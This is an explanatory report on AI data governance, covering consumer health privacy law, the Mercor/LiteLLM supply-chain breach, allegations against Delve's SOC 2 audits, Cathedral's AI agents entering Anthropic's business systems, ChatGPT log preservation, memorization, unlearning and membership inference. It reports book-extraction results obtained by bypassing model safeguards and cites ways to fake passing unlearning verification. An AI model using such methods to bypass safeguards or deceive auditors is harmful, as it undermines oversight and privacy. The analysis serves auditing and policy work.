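When a user disconnects a hospital account, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT quoted from them stays in the chat history until the user deletes those chats.

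### Consumer health data and the law

The United States has no general privacy law, so each company largely sets its own rules for health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made this point in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, so it could bring a case if OpenAI trained on a conversation it had promised not to use. The November notice makes no exception for conversations held under the old promise, between July and November. The FTC has long taken the view that a company cannot simply apply weaker privacy terms to data it collected under stronger ones. An auditor should therefore check which conversations OpenAI used and when they took place.

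The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule applies to personal health records that HIPAA doesn't cover. These are electronic records that can draw on several sources and exist mainly for the individual's own use. Health in ChatGPT seems to qualify because it combines hospital records with data from Apple Health. It is less clear whether an ordinary chat with one pasted note qualifies. Where the rule applies, the company must notify affected people within 60 days of discovering a breach and must also notify the FTC. A disclosure the user did not authorize can count as a breach even without a hack.

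Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act generally requires consent before a company collects health data beyond what it needs for the service the consumer requested. It also gives people the right to have their data deleted and to sue. Nevada has a similar law but does not allow private suits. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some information in its health feature may fall under both laws. Neither state audits companies in advance, so enforcement depends on someone discovering a violation that may not be visible from outside the company.

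### Extending HIPAA's duties

Privacy advocates argue that health information needs legal protection wherever it goes. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at EPIC, told reporters that OpenAI "is only bound by its own disclosures and promises" and could change its terms at any time. The November notice supports her argument, since it weakened OpenAI's promise on training less than four months after the July launch. A hospital's business associate, by contrast, must comply with HIPAA even if it changes its own terms.

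Developers also appear able to handle health data under stricter rules. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell hospitals versions of their products covered by business associate agreements, often using the same models as their consumer products. Extending the duties in these agreements to consumer products would cost money, but the companies would not have to invent the safeguards.

The main practical objection is that health data is hard to define. Someone who asks for a restaurant without peanuts is revealing an allergy. OpenAI found that among people who had its separate health space, more than 70 percent of health-related conversations took place outside it. A law covering only designated health features would miss most of these conversations, while one covering every mention of health would reach nearly the whole chatbot, as well as search engines and perhaps supermarkets' shopping apps.

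HIPAA may also be the wrong set of rules to copy. It lets hospitals use records for treatment, payment and their own operations without asking the patient each time, and a similar allowance for a chatbot company's "operations" could be very broad. Small app makers would find compliance harder than OpenAI would. HHS audits few of the organizations HIPAA already covers, so it could not properly inspect all the new companies.

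These objections are convincing against a law that treats every holder of health data like a hospital, but much weaker against a narrower law for records that patients transfer from their health care providers. Those records arrive through an identifiable connection, so neither the company nor an auditor has to guess what counts as health data. The law could restrict how the company uses the records, require it to delete them and set a deadline for reporting breaches.

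It would also have to cover conversations that use the records. Otherwise, a company could train on ChatGPT's summary of a blood test without training on the original file. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that covering these conversations is impossible, because it promised to do so in July.

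## Suppliers and disputed certificates: Mercor, Delve and Anthropic in 2026

Frontier AI developers share sensitive data with many other companies, including those that produce training data and those that provide software for sales, hiring and internal messages. HIPAA's duties apply to the hospital that holds a patient's record and to the contractors and subcontractors that receive it. Training data has no comparable federal protection, so developers rely mainly on contracts and on their suppliers' security certificates.

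### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist* (Gupta, 2026) reports that on March 31, 2026, Mercor confirmed a security incident. The incident was connected to an attack on LiteLLM, open-source software that programmers use to link their applications to AI models from different companies.

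According to LiteLLM's timeline of the attack (2026), a malicious version of its software appeared on PyPI, a public site from which programmers download code, at 10:39 UTC on March 24. A second soon followed, and PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM traced the problem to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised earlier. The malicious code collected login credentials, which attackers could use to enter other companies' systems.

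Forty minutes was long enough to do a lot of damage. Programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, as Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported. At 3 million downloads a day, spread evenly, the number in 40 minutes would be:

3,000,000 × 40 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 83,000

Many of those would be repeat downloads by the same companies, or downloads of older, safe versions. Still, Mercor's description of itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected is believable.

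It is much less clear what the attackers took from Mercor.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Mercor had a breach linked to LiteLLM | Mercor confirmed it |
| The thieves took up to four terabytes, including source code and database records | Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claims this |
| The stolen data includes Slack messages, internal tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems | Lapsus$ published samples that appear to show these |
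| The breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects | Unconfirmed reports |

The Record reported that Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen hundreds of gigabytes from Mercor. An extortion gang has a reason to exaggerate, since it can demand a bigger ransom for a bigger theft. Mercor has reasons to reveal as little as it can. It hired outside forensic investigators but did not answer reporters' questions about the gang's claims.

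OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor. The entry also states as fact that AI training information was exposed, which is more than Mercor has confirmed. Nolan's article reports no response from Anthropic or OpenAI. Gupta reports that people have filed class actions over the breach. Stopping work with a supplier keeps new data away from it but does not recover any data already stolen.

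The experts' work is training data even while it is on Mercor's computers. An auditor could therefore examine every system OpenAI owns, find no problems, and learn nothing about the copies at Mercor.

### How a SOC 2 engagement works

LiteLLM had security certificates at the time of the attack. TechInformed reported that its website advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certification under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. According to DigitalToday, LiteLLM had twice hired the compliance company Delve to help it get certified. A few days before the attack, an anonymous author had accused Delve of fabricating audit evidence. The press soon linked the two stories, but LiteLLM attributes the attack to the compromised scanner. That explanation gives no reason to think that its certificates contributed to the breach or that better ones would have prevented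 it.

In a SOC 2 engagement, the client chooses which service is examined, which optional criteria apply and, for a Type 2 report, what period the report covers. The client also hires and pays the licensed accounting firm that does the examination.

The auditor then designs tests, examines evidence and records any exceptions, cases where a control did not work as described. For example, if the client promises to close employees' accounts on the day they leave, the auditor might pick 25 former employees and compare the date each one left with the date their account was closed. At the end, an "unqualified" opinion means the managers' description of the system is fair and the controls were adequate in all important respects. A "qualified" opinion means the same apart from stated problems.

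The accounting profession requires auditors to be independent. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the anonymous post that made the accusations, sets out the main rules. Auditors may not take on management's responsibilities, and must design the tests, evaluate the evidence and reach the conclusions independently.

These rules allow auditors to take payment from the companies they audit. Public companies pay their financial auditors too, but a federal oversight board inspects those auditors and can punish them. The board does not inspect SOC 2 work. State boards license the accounting firms that do this work, and other accountants check a sample of each firm's work in a peer review, usually every three years. Cloud companies also pay their FedRAMP assessors, who face similar doubts about their independence.

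Compliance platforms like Delve can make the conflict worse, because an audit firm that relies on a platform for clients has much more reason to please the platform than to please any single client. According to TechInformed, Delve's customers can bring their own auditor or use one from its network. Suppose a platform sends 250 clients a year to a small audit firm that charges each of them $3,000. If the firm refuses one client a clean report, it may lose $3,000, but if the platform then stops recommending it, it loses $750,000 a year.

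### The allegations against Delve

DeepDelver works for a company that used Delve and wrote the post with people at other client companies. In December 2025, someone had emailed several hundred Delve clients to tell them that their audit reports were in a publicly accessible spreadsheet and were fraudulent. DeepDelver's group then compared the leaked reports with their own experience of the product. They allege that:

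- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and the audit firms approved them without proper checks.
- The platform gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.
- Clients could publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any of the work. The page for DeepDelver's company listed a penetration test (an attempt by hired testers to break in) and data recovery exercises, neither of which had happened.

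The best-known allegation is that 493 of 494 leaked Delve reports were nearly identical and shared a typo (WeMoral, *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*). Inc. reported that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates.

Templates could explain much of the similarity between the leaked reports. SOC 2 auditors all use the same criteria, and their opinions follow set wording. Even a shared typo could come from a template. But the descriptions of clients' systems, the tests and the exceptions should vary because the companies are different. A fair comparison would exclude the standard wording. It would also use the signed versions, since ComplianceHub describes the leaked reports as drafts and an auditor may have corrected them before signing.

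The low price is another reason for suspicion. DeepDelver's company negotiated Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000 for SOC 2, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. The price doesn't prove that anyone fabricated evidence, but a buyer should have wondered how much work it could cover.

DeepDelver had doubts, and admits to adopting security policies that the company knew were inaccurate. The author is therefore a useful witness to how the product worked, but has a motive to blame Delve for the company's own choices.

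Delve calls the post's claims false and misleading. It denies faking evidence or signing audit reports, and says that independent, licensed firms collect the evidence and issue the reports. This answers only part of the accusation, because an auditor's signature does not show who wrote the report's conclusions. Delve also offered its customers free re-audits and penetration tests. The offer does not settle whether the original reports were sound, because a company might make it either to reassure customers or to replace bad reports.

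Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, later cut ties with it, and a class action followed, according to WeMoral. Neither event establishes whether the reports were fraudulent. A finding by a court or a state accountancy board would be much stronger evidence than leaked drafts, because either could demand the auditors' working papers, which should show what the auditors tested and when. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, finds the allegations specific enough to take seriously but has not verified them. He also blames the wider industry for reducing SOC 2 to ticking boxes.

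### LiteLLM's new report

LiteLLM left Delve at the end of March. Its chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify with Vanta, a rival platform, and was looking for independent auditors. DigitalToday reported that LiteLLM would choose the auditor itself, which should reduce the auditor's dependence on the platform.

An independent auditor validated the new Type 2 report, according to LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. A customer should check which months the report covers, because if that period began before LiteLLM switched from Delve, the auditor may have used some records from LiteLLM's time with Delve.

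By the end of March, LiteLLM had also rebuilt its software release pipeline. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the new pipeline, first used for a version published on March 30, as having isolated environments and stronger security checks. An auditor who relied on records from February would have been reviewing a pipeline that LiteLLM no longer used.

On October 21, attackers compromised the release pipeline again. They published a version containing malware that stole credentials, Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) reported that day in *Contained*. Customers using the private enterprise release were not affected. The second attack shows why a customer should check whether an audit report covers the free software, the enterprise release or both. It does not show that the new audit was poor, since an auditor tests a sample of controls and does not promise that every attack will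 fail.

### Reading a supplier's report

Suppose a developer wants to hire a company whose doctors write model answers to medical questions. The company sends its SOC 2 Type 2 report, and the developer reads it on November 15.

| What to check | What the report shows | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 1 to June 30 | What has changed in the four and a half months since? |
| Boundary | The website where doctors submit their answers | Do the answers also go into chat messages, support tickets or laptops? |
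| Exceptions | 2 of 25 former employees sampled still had open accounts | How many such accounts were there in total, and has someone closed them? |
| Excluded suppliers | The cloud host | Does the host have its own report for the same period? |
| Auditor | A small firm that a compliance platform recommended | Is it licensed, what did its last peer review find, and how much of its work comes from the platform? |

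The supplier may offer a "bridge letter" in which its managers state that nothing important has changed since June. The auditor has not tested that statement, so it is about as reliable as the managers' word.

The exceptions deserve more attention than the overall opinion, which may be unqualified despite them. Two open accounts in a sample of 25 is 8 percent, which would mean 24 open accounts if 300 people left during the period. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from about 3 to 78. One of those accounts might belong to an engineer who could download every answer the doctors had written.

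Leaving the cloud host out of a supplier's audit is common and often sensible, because the host usually has its own auditor. Under this "carve-out" method, the supplier's report lists the host's services and the controls the host is supposed to have, but the supplier's auditor does not test those controls. The developer has to get the host's report and check whether it covers them. That report may leave out further suppliers.

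Open-source software of the kind involved in the Mercor breach is easier to miss, even for a careful reader of SOC 2 reports. If a supplier downloads LiteLLM and runs it on its own machines, LiteLLM is a component of the supplier's systems and may not appear in the report's list of excluded suppliers. To find it, the developer would need an inventory of the software in those systems.

For an ISO 27001 certificate, the developer should check whether a recognized accreditation body has approved the certification body that issued it. The developer should also read the statement of scope, because the certificate may cover only one office or product.

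### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

On October 26, 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems through third-party software. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which lets outsiders look for vulnerabilities and rewards them for finding any. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, noted that neither the software vendors nor the vulnerabilities had been named publicly.

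The two companies agree that the intrusion happened, but they describe it differently.

| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Less than 12 hours to find ways in | Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| What the agents reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records |
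| What they did not reach | It kept access to data to a minimum | Claude users' conversations, source code and model weights |
| Conduct | It followed good practice in security research | It broke the program's rules by not disclosing all its activity, and overstated the danger to national security |

Much of this is compatible. Cathedral could have failed for days against Anthropic's software and then needed less than 12 hours with the business tools. One would also expect a human resources system to contain salaries and job offers. The disagreements are about how serious the intrusion was and how Cathedral behaved.

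Both companies have an interest in how people see the claimed hack. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, so a famous target is good publicity. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that one of Cathedral's founders was also involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data.

Anthropic told the Washington Post that its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the statement. It is unclear whether "the same day" means the day of the first alert or the day of Cathedral's report, and how much activity the monitoring missed. The timing matters because a company that waits for an intruder to report itself has not really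 detected the intrusion. An auditor could settle both points by comparing Cathedral's records with Anthropic's logs and those of the software vendors.

If Anthropic is right about the conversations and model weights, its most sensitive data stayed safe, but the agents still reached customers' contact details and user account records. An assessment limited to the systems that run Claude could have been accurate and still missed the sales software that held those records. Messages about unreleased models are also sensitive, though they are neither training data nor deployment data.

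### When a certificate is not enough

A developer that accepts a bad certificate may face the consequences itself. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable. Similarly, a hospital's duty under HIPAA to protect patients' information does not end when a contractor produces a certificate.

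Developers could instead inspect suppliers themselves. A developer that spends a week a year on each of 500 suppliers needs about ten full-time inspectors, which a frontier AI developer can afford. Suppliers would have a harder time, because one with 100 customers might have to host 100 inspections a year. Shared reports avoid this repetition. A company that supplies office furniture needs a certificate at most.

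Direct testing makes more sense for suppliers that hold training data or whose software can reach sensitive systems. A developer's contract with a data supplier could give the developer the right to test the supplier's systems and see its software inventory. The contract could also require the supplier to delete each batch of data soon after delivery, so that less could be stolen in a later breach.

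Developers can also protect themselves against compromised software without judging anyone's certificate. A company that waited three days before installing any new version of LiteLLM would have avoided the malicious versions released in March, which were online for only 40 minutes. But urgent security fixes would also arrive three days late unless someone reviewed and approved them sooner.

All these measures work only if the developer chooses to demand them and the supplier agrees. Contractors under HIPAA were in much the same position until the HITECH Act made them directly liable for security failures. A similar law for AI would give a company like Mercor its own duties to protect training data, whatever its customers had negotiated. The law would be harder to apply to LiteLLM, which publishes free software that thousands of companies install without signing a contract or telling LiteLLM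 what data they will run through it.

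## Deleting data from logs and trained models

A developer can require its suppliers to delete each batch of training data after delivery, but it then has to check that they did. Hospitals and ordinary users face the same problem when they ask the developer to delete their data. One conversation with a chatbot may exist in a live database, a backup, a safety log and a training set, and it may already have been used to train a model.

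### Returning or destroying health information

According to HHS's *Do the HIPAA Rules require a CSP to maintain ePHI*, a business associate must return or destroy a hospital's patient information when the contract ends, if feasible, and generally has no duty to keep it longer. If neither is feasible, it must keep protecting the information. Typical wording in Law Insider's collection of contract clauses, *Obligations of Business Associate Upon Termination*, then limits the associate's use of the information to the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. Another clause requires the associate to recover information from its subcontractors first.

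HIPAA's rules do not define "feasible", and a trained model would be a hard case. HHS accepts that a contractor may combine data from several sources in a way that makes the original data "unreturnable". HHS was discussing hospitals' access to their own records rather than deletion, but training mixes data even more thoroughly, so a developer could argue that it cannot feasibly remove one hospital's notes from a model. Even if HHS agreed, the developer would struggle to justify selling that model to other hospitals under the limit on further use. If it had fine-tuned a separate model for the hospital, it could delete that whole model.

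The proof that a business associate has destroyed data is usually its own statement. Some contracts require a written certificate, as examples on Law Insider show. The associate must also make its internal practices, books and records available to HHS, a term that HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* lists as mandatory. An HHS investigator could use those records to check the certificate.

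### Erasing storage

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines sanitization as making access to data infeasible for a given level of effort. Cyber Compliance Watch summarizes the three methods. Clearing overwrites the storage that users can access, purging uses stronger techniques meant to prevent recovery in a laboratory, and destroying means shredding or burning the device.

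The guidance separates verification, which confirms that the erasure ran successfully, from validation, which confirms that the data is gone. Blancco, which sells erasure software, lists what a sanitization certificate should record, including the device's serial number and the method. Such a certificate suits a hospital disposing of an old hard drive, but a developer deleting one conversation can't shred the disk, because it also holds other people's conversations.

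Cryptographic erasure is more useful here, and NIST (2025) expanded its guidelines on it. Suppose a developer encrypts each customer's conversations with a separate key. When the customer leaves, the developer destroys every copy of the key, and the encrypted conversations become unreadable, even in a forgotten backup. But an engineer who had copied some of them into a training set would have decrypted them first, and that copy would still be readable. Neither HIPAA's duty nor NIST's methods help much with copies that nobody can locate.

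### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train AI models. Other news organizations brought similar suits. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their articles for users, but OpenAI's policy was to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a blanket preservation request and instead asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted (Wang, *Order*, 2025). OpenAI never said whether it would, and on May 13 she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later, she refused to reconsider.

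OpenAI (2025) objected that the order to preserve user data forced it to break its promises to users. It also argued that the plaintiffs had no evidence that people were especially likely to delete chats containing news articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein disagreed, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats to hide copyright infringement.

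| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 13, 2025 | Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise delete |
| May 27, 2025 | Wang clarified that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise |
| June 26, 2025 | Stein left the order in place |
| September 26, 2025 | OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted logs ended, under an agreement filed on October 9 |
| December 15, 2025 | OpenAI gave the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations |
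| March 9, 2026 | Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs |

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero data retention. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention. The order therefore overrode the deletion terms of most ordinary users but not those of the customers with the strongest contracts.

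If a patient had pasted her doctor's note into the free version of ChatGPT and deleted the chat on June 1, 2025, OpenAI would normally have erased it by July 1, but a court's preservation order required OpenAI to move it to separate storage. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving new logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains the plaintiffs had named.

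In October 2025 OpenAI said the stored data dated from April to September. The data probably starts in April because, under the 30-day policy, chats that users deleted in mid-April still existed when the order arrived. Only a small, audited legal and security team could access the data, and OpenAI said it would not give the data to the plaintiffs "at this time".

This episode would have complicated any audit of OpenAI's retention policy. In its objection, OpenAI listed SOC 2 Type 2 compliance and business associate agreements among the protections it offered API customers. OpenAI now says its SOC 2 examination covers confidentiality and privacy for the API and its business products. An auditor testing the 30-day limit in the summer of 2025 would have found API logs kept well beyond it, but OpenAI would still have been following its policy, which exempts data it is legally required to keep.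 A customer could read a clean audit report without learning that its deleted logs still existed. An audit report on deletion should therefore state which data is under a legal hold and since when.

### Handing over the logs

The conversations that OpenAI later gave the plaintiffs seem to have been a different set. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 through November 2024, but agreed to start with 20 million. On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld the order to produce them, finding that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that access controls limit what the plaintiffs can copy or print, and that Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users'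 conversations in a separate case.

OpenAI's first version contained 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, and Wang called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. An auditor who receives de-identified logs could have the same trouble, because heavy redaction may remove the details needed to trace a conversation.

In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI for its handling of the logs. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after May 13, 2025, and had to replace more than a million of the 20 million selected for the sample. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search a large set of logs for their articles, although it had tools to do so and held 78 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according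 to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

These are one side's allegations, and the public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony behind them. But Wang had told the parties in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about how and whether OpenAI had complied. In March she postponed a decision on an earlier sanctions request, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The main copyright claims were still awaiting a ruling in November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). If lawyers with court orders and sworn testimony still disagree about what OpenAI deleted, an auditor on a short visit shouldn't rely on engineers' descriptions of what they can find.

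Deleting training data can also remove evidence of how a developer used it. In January 2026, OpenAI was trying to avoid giving authors and newspapers its messages with lawyers about deleting pirated data. Judge Stein said OpenAI's changing position was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). A developer could avoid some of these disputes by recording digital fingerprints of the files before deleting them. An auditor could then check whether a particular file had been in the dataset, even though the developer no longer had its contents.

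An auditor can test routine deletion by planting conversations. Suppose the auditor creates 300 chats from ordinary-looking accounts, deletes them, waits 30 days and searches for a distinctive phrase from each. If none turns up, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below:

3 ÷ 300 = 1 percent

If a service's users delete a billion chats, 1 percent would still be 10 million chats. The result also applies only to the places the auditor searched.

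### Orders to delete models

The FTC has ordered several companies to delete models as well as data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Another law firm, Locke Lord (2024), describes the more recent orders.

| Company | Data at issue | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' data | Algorithms that came even partly from the data |
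| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos in a storage app | Models and algorithms developed even partly with the data |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Biometric data | AI tools built with the data |
| X-Mode Social, 2024 | Location data | Models and algorithms developed with the data |
| Avast, 2024 | Browsing data | Models and algorithms derived from the data |

The Everalbum case is the closest to that of a chatbot developer that keeps deleted chats. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to delete the content of users who deactivated their accounts but kept it indefinitely, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegation. It had 90 days to delete the affected models, including face recognition technology that users' photos had merely improved, as Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out.

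The FTC's order required Everalbum to confirm the deletion in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could ask for records later, but the order did not require an outside expert to search the company's computers.

A sworn statement may be enough for a small company with a few face recognition models. A frontier AI developer would find it much harder even to work out which models the order covered. An order worded like Everalbum's could require a developer to delete a model because of one improperly used chat among 10 trillion tokens of training data. It might also require deleting later models, since developers train some of them on data that earlier models generated.

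Regulators are unlikely to apply the remedy that strictly. According to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though all options remained available. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement in which the dating company OkCupid agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal paper, reports that other enforcers and private litigants have begun to seek model deletion, sometimes for reasons other than unlawful data collection.

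### What models memorize

Deleting a model makes more sense if the model still contains the data. In training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more likely. The model may learn to reproduce whole passages, which researchers call memorization. They usually test for it by giving the model the start of a passage and comparing its continuation with the original.

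*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito, Jagielski et al., 2023) tested memorization in GPT-J, an open model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed et al., 2025) measured how much of the first Harry Potter book open models could reproduce. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo et al., 2026) tested commercial models on the same book.

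| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Continue passages from its own training data | At least 1% of the training data memorized |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reproduce 50-token excerpts of the book at least half the time | 42% of the book |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reproduce the book nearly word for word, with safeguards bypassed | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same, with no need to bypass safeguards | 76.8% |
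| Grok 3 | The same, with no need to bypass safeguards | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | The same, with safeguards bypassed | 4.0%, after which it refused to continue |

Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates may not hold for current ones. A famous novel is also an unusual case, because the web has many copies and quotations of it. Carlini and colleagues found that models memorize a passage more readily the more often it appears in the training data, and a patient's note may appear only once.

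A rough calculation also suggests that models cannot retain most of what they read. Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's weights). At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold:

70 billion × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 31.5 billion bytes

Ten trillion tokens of English text take up roughly 40 trillion bytes, over a thousand times as much. The estimate is approximate because it comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and because text can be compressed.

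Even if the average risk is low, a model may expose some people's records. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the text they recovered had appeared in only one training document.

A filter or a refusal can keep memorized text from users without removing it from the model, so GPT-4.1's low rate does not show that it memorized less than the other models. OpenAI has used a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles, and the 88 million logs in the New York Times case predate that filter. To find out what the model retains, an auditor needs to test it without the filter.

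### Removing one record from a model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. The surest method is to delete the data from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. If training takes three months, a developer cannot do this for each of the thousands of users who delete something every day. But it can leave the deleted data out of the next model's training set and set a date for retiring the old model.

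In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to retrain with less computation. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, on a twentieth of the data. But each model learns from much less data, whereas frontier developers train a single large model on nearly all their data.

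Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. One method reverses the usual training step to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. This is fast, but it may only make the information harder to extract.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) tested approximate methods on 200 invented authors. The researchers trained models on 20 questions and answers about each author, then tried to remove the information about some of them. Because nobody had written about these authors before, the researchers could compare the result with a model that had never been trained on them. None of the methods worked well.

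Later experiments recovered information that models had supposedly unlearned. Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, stored model weights at lower numerical precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run. For unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, this raised the average share of unwanted knowledge that remained from 21 percent to 83 percent. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the removed facts, and the models then recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on other removed facts.

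An auditor who only asked these models questions would have passed many of them. The auditor should at least repeat the test after reducing the precision of the weights and after some retraining. These tests can show that unlearning failed but can't prove that it succeeded.

Examining the weights does not prove deletion either. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi, Jia, Shumailov and Papernot showed that training with a record and training without it can produce the same weights, and concluded that an auditor has to examine the procedure the developer followed. Even that may not catch a dishonest developer. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen, Shen and Li, 2024) describes ways to pass verification tests while the model keeps what it learned from the data.

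### Testing whether a model used a record

A user who opted out of training may want to know whether the developer trained on her chats anyway. A tester can look for evidence in the model's behavior with a membership inference test. Models usually assign a higher probability to text they trained on, so the tester checks whether the model assigns a suspiciously high probability to her chats.

These tests work poorly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) tried several on open models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that in most settings they barely did better than guessing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) used a stronger test that needs much more computation.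 Given one record the model had trained on and one it had not, the test would pick the right one less than 70 percent of the time in practical settings, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Suppose a test flags 5 percent of the records a model trained on and 1 percent of those it did not. An auditor applies it to 10,000 chats from users who had opted out, and the developer had trained the model on 100 of them anyway. The test would flag about 5 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so about 95 percent of the flagged chats would be ones the model had not trained on.

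In a real case the auditor may not even know the false alarm rate, because measuring it requires similar chats that the model certainly did not train on, and these are hard to find. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr (2024) make this objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* and recommend planting random text in advance.

An auditor could write 1,000 random strings, choose one at random and type it into chats from an account that has opted out of training. When the next model comes out, the auditor ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability the model assigns them. If the developer honored the opt-out, the planted string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. A middling rank is weak evidence of compliance, because a model can train on a string and retain no measurable trace of it. Using the string in many chats would make the test more sensitive,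 but the developer's software might discard repetitive text before training.

### Proofs of what a model trained on

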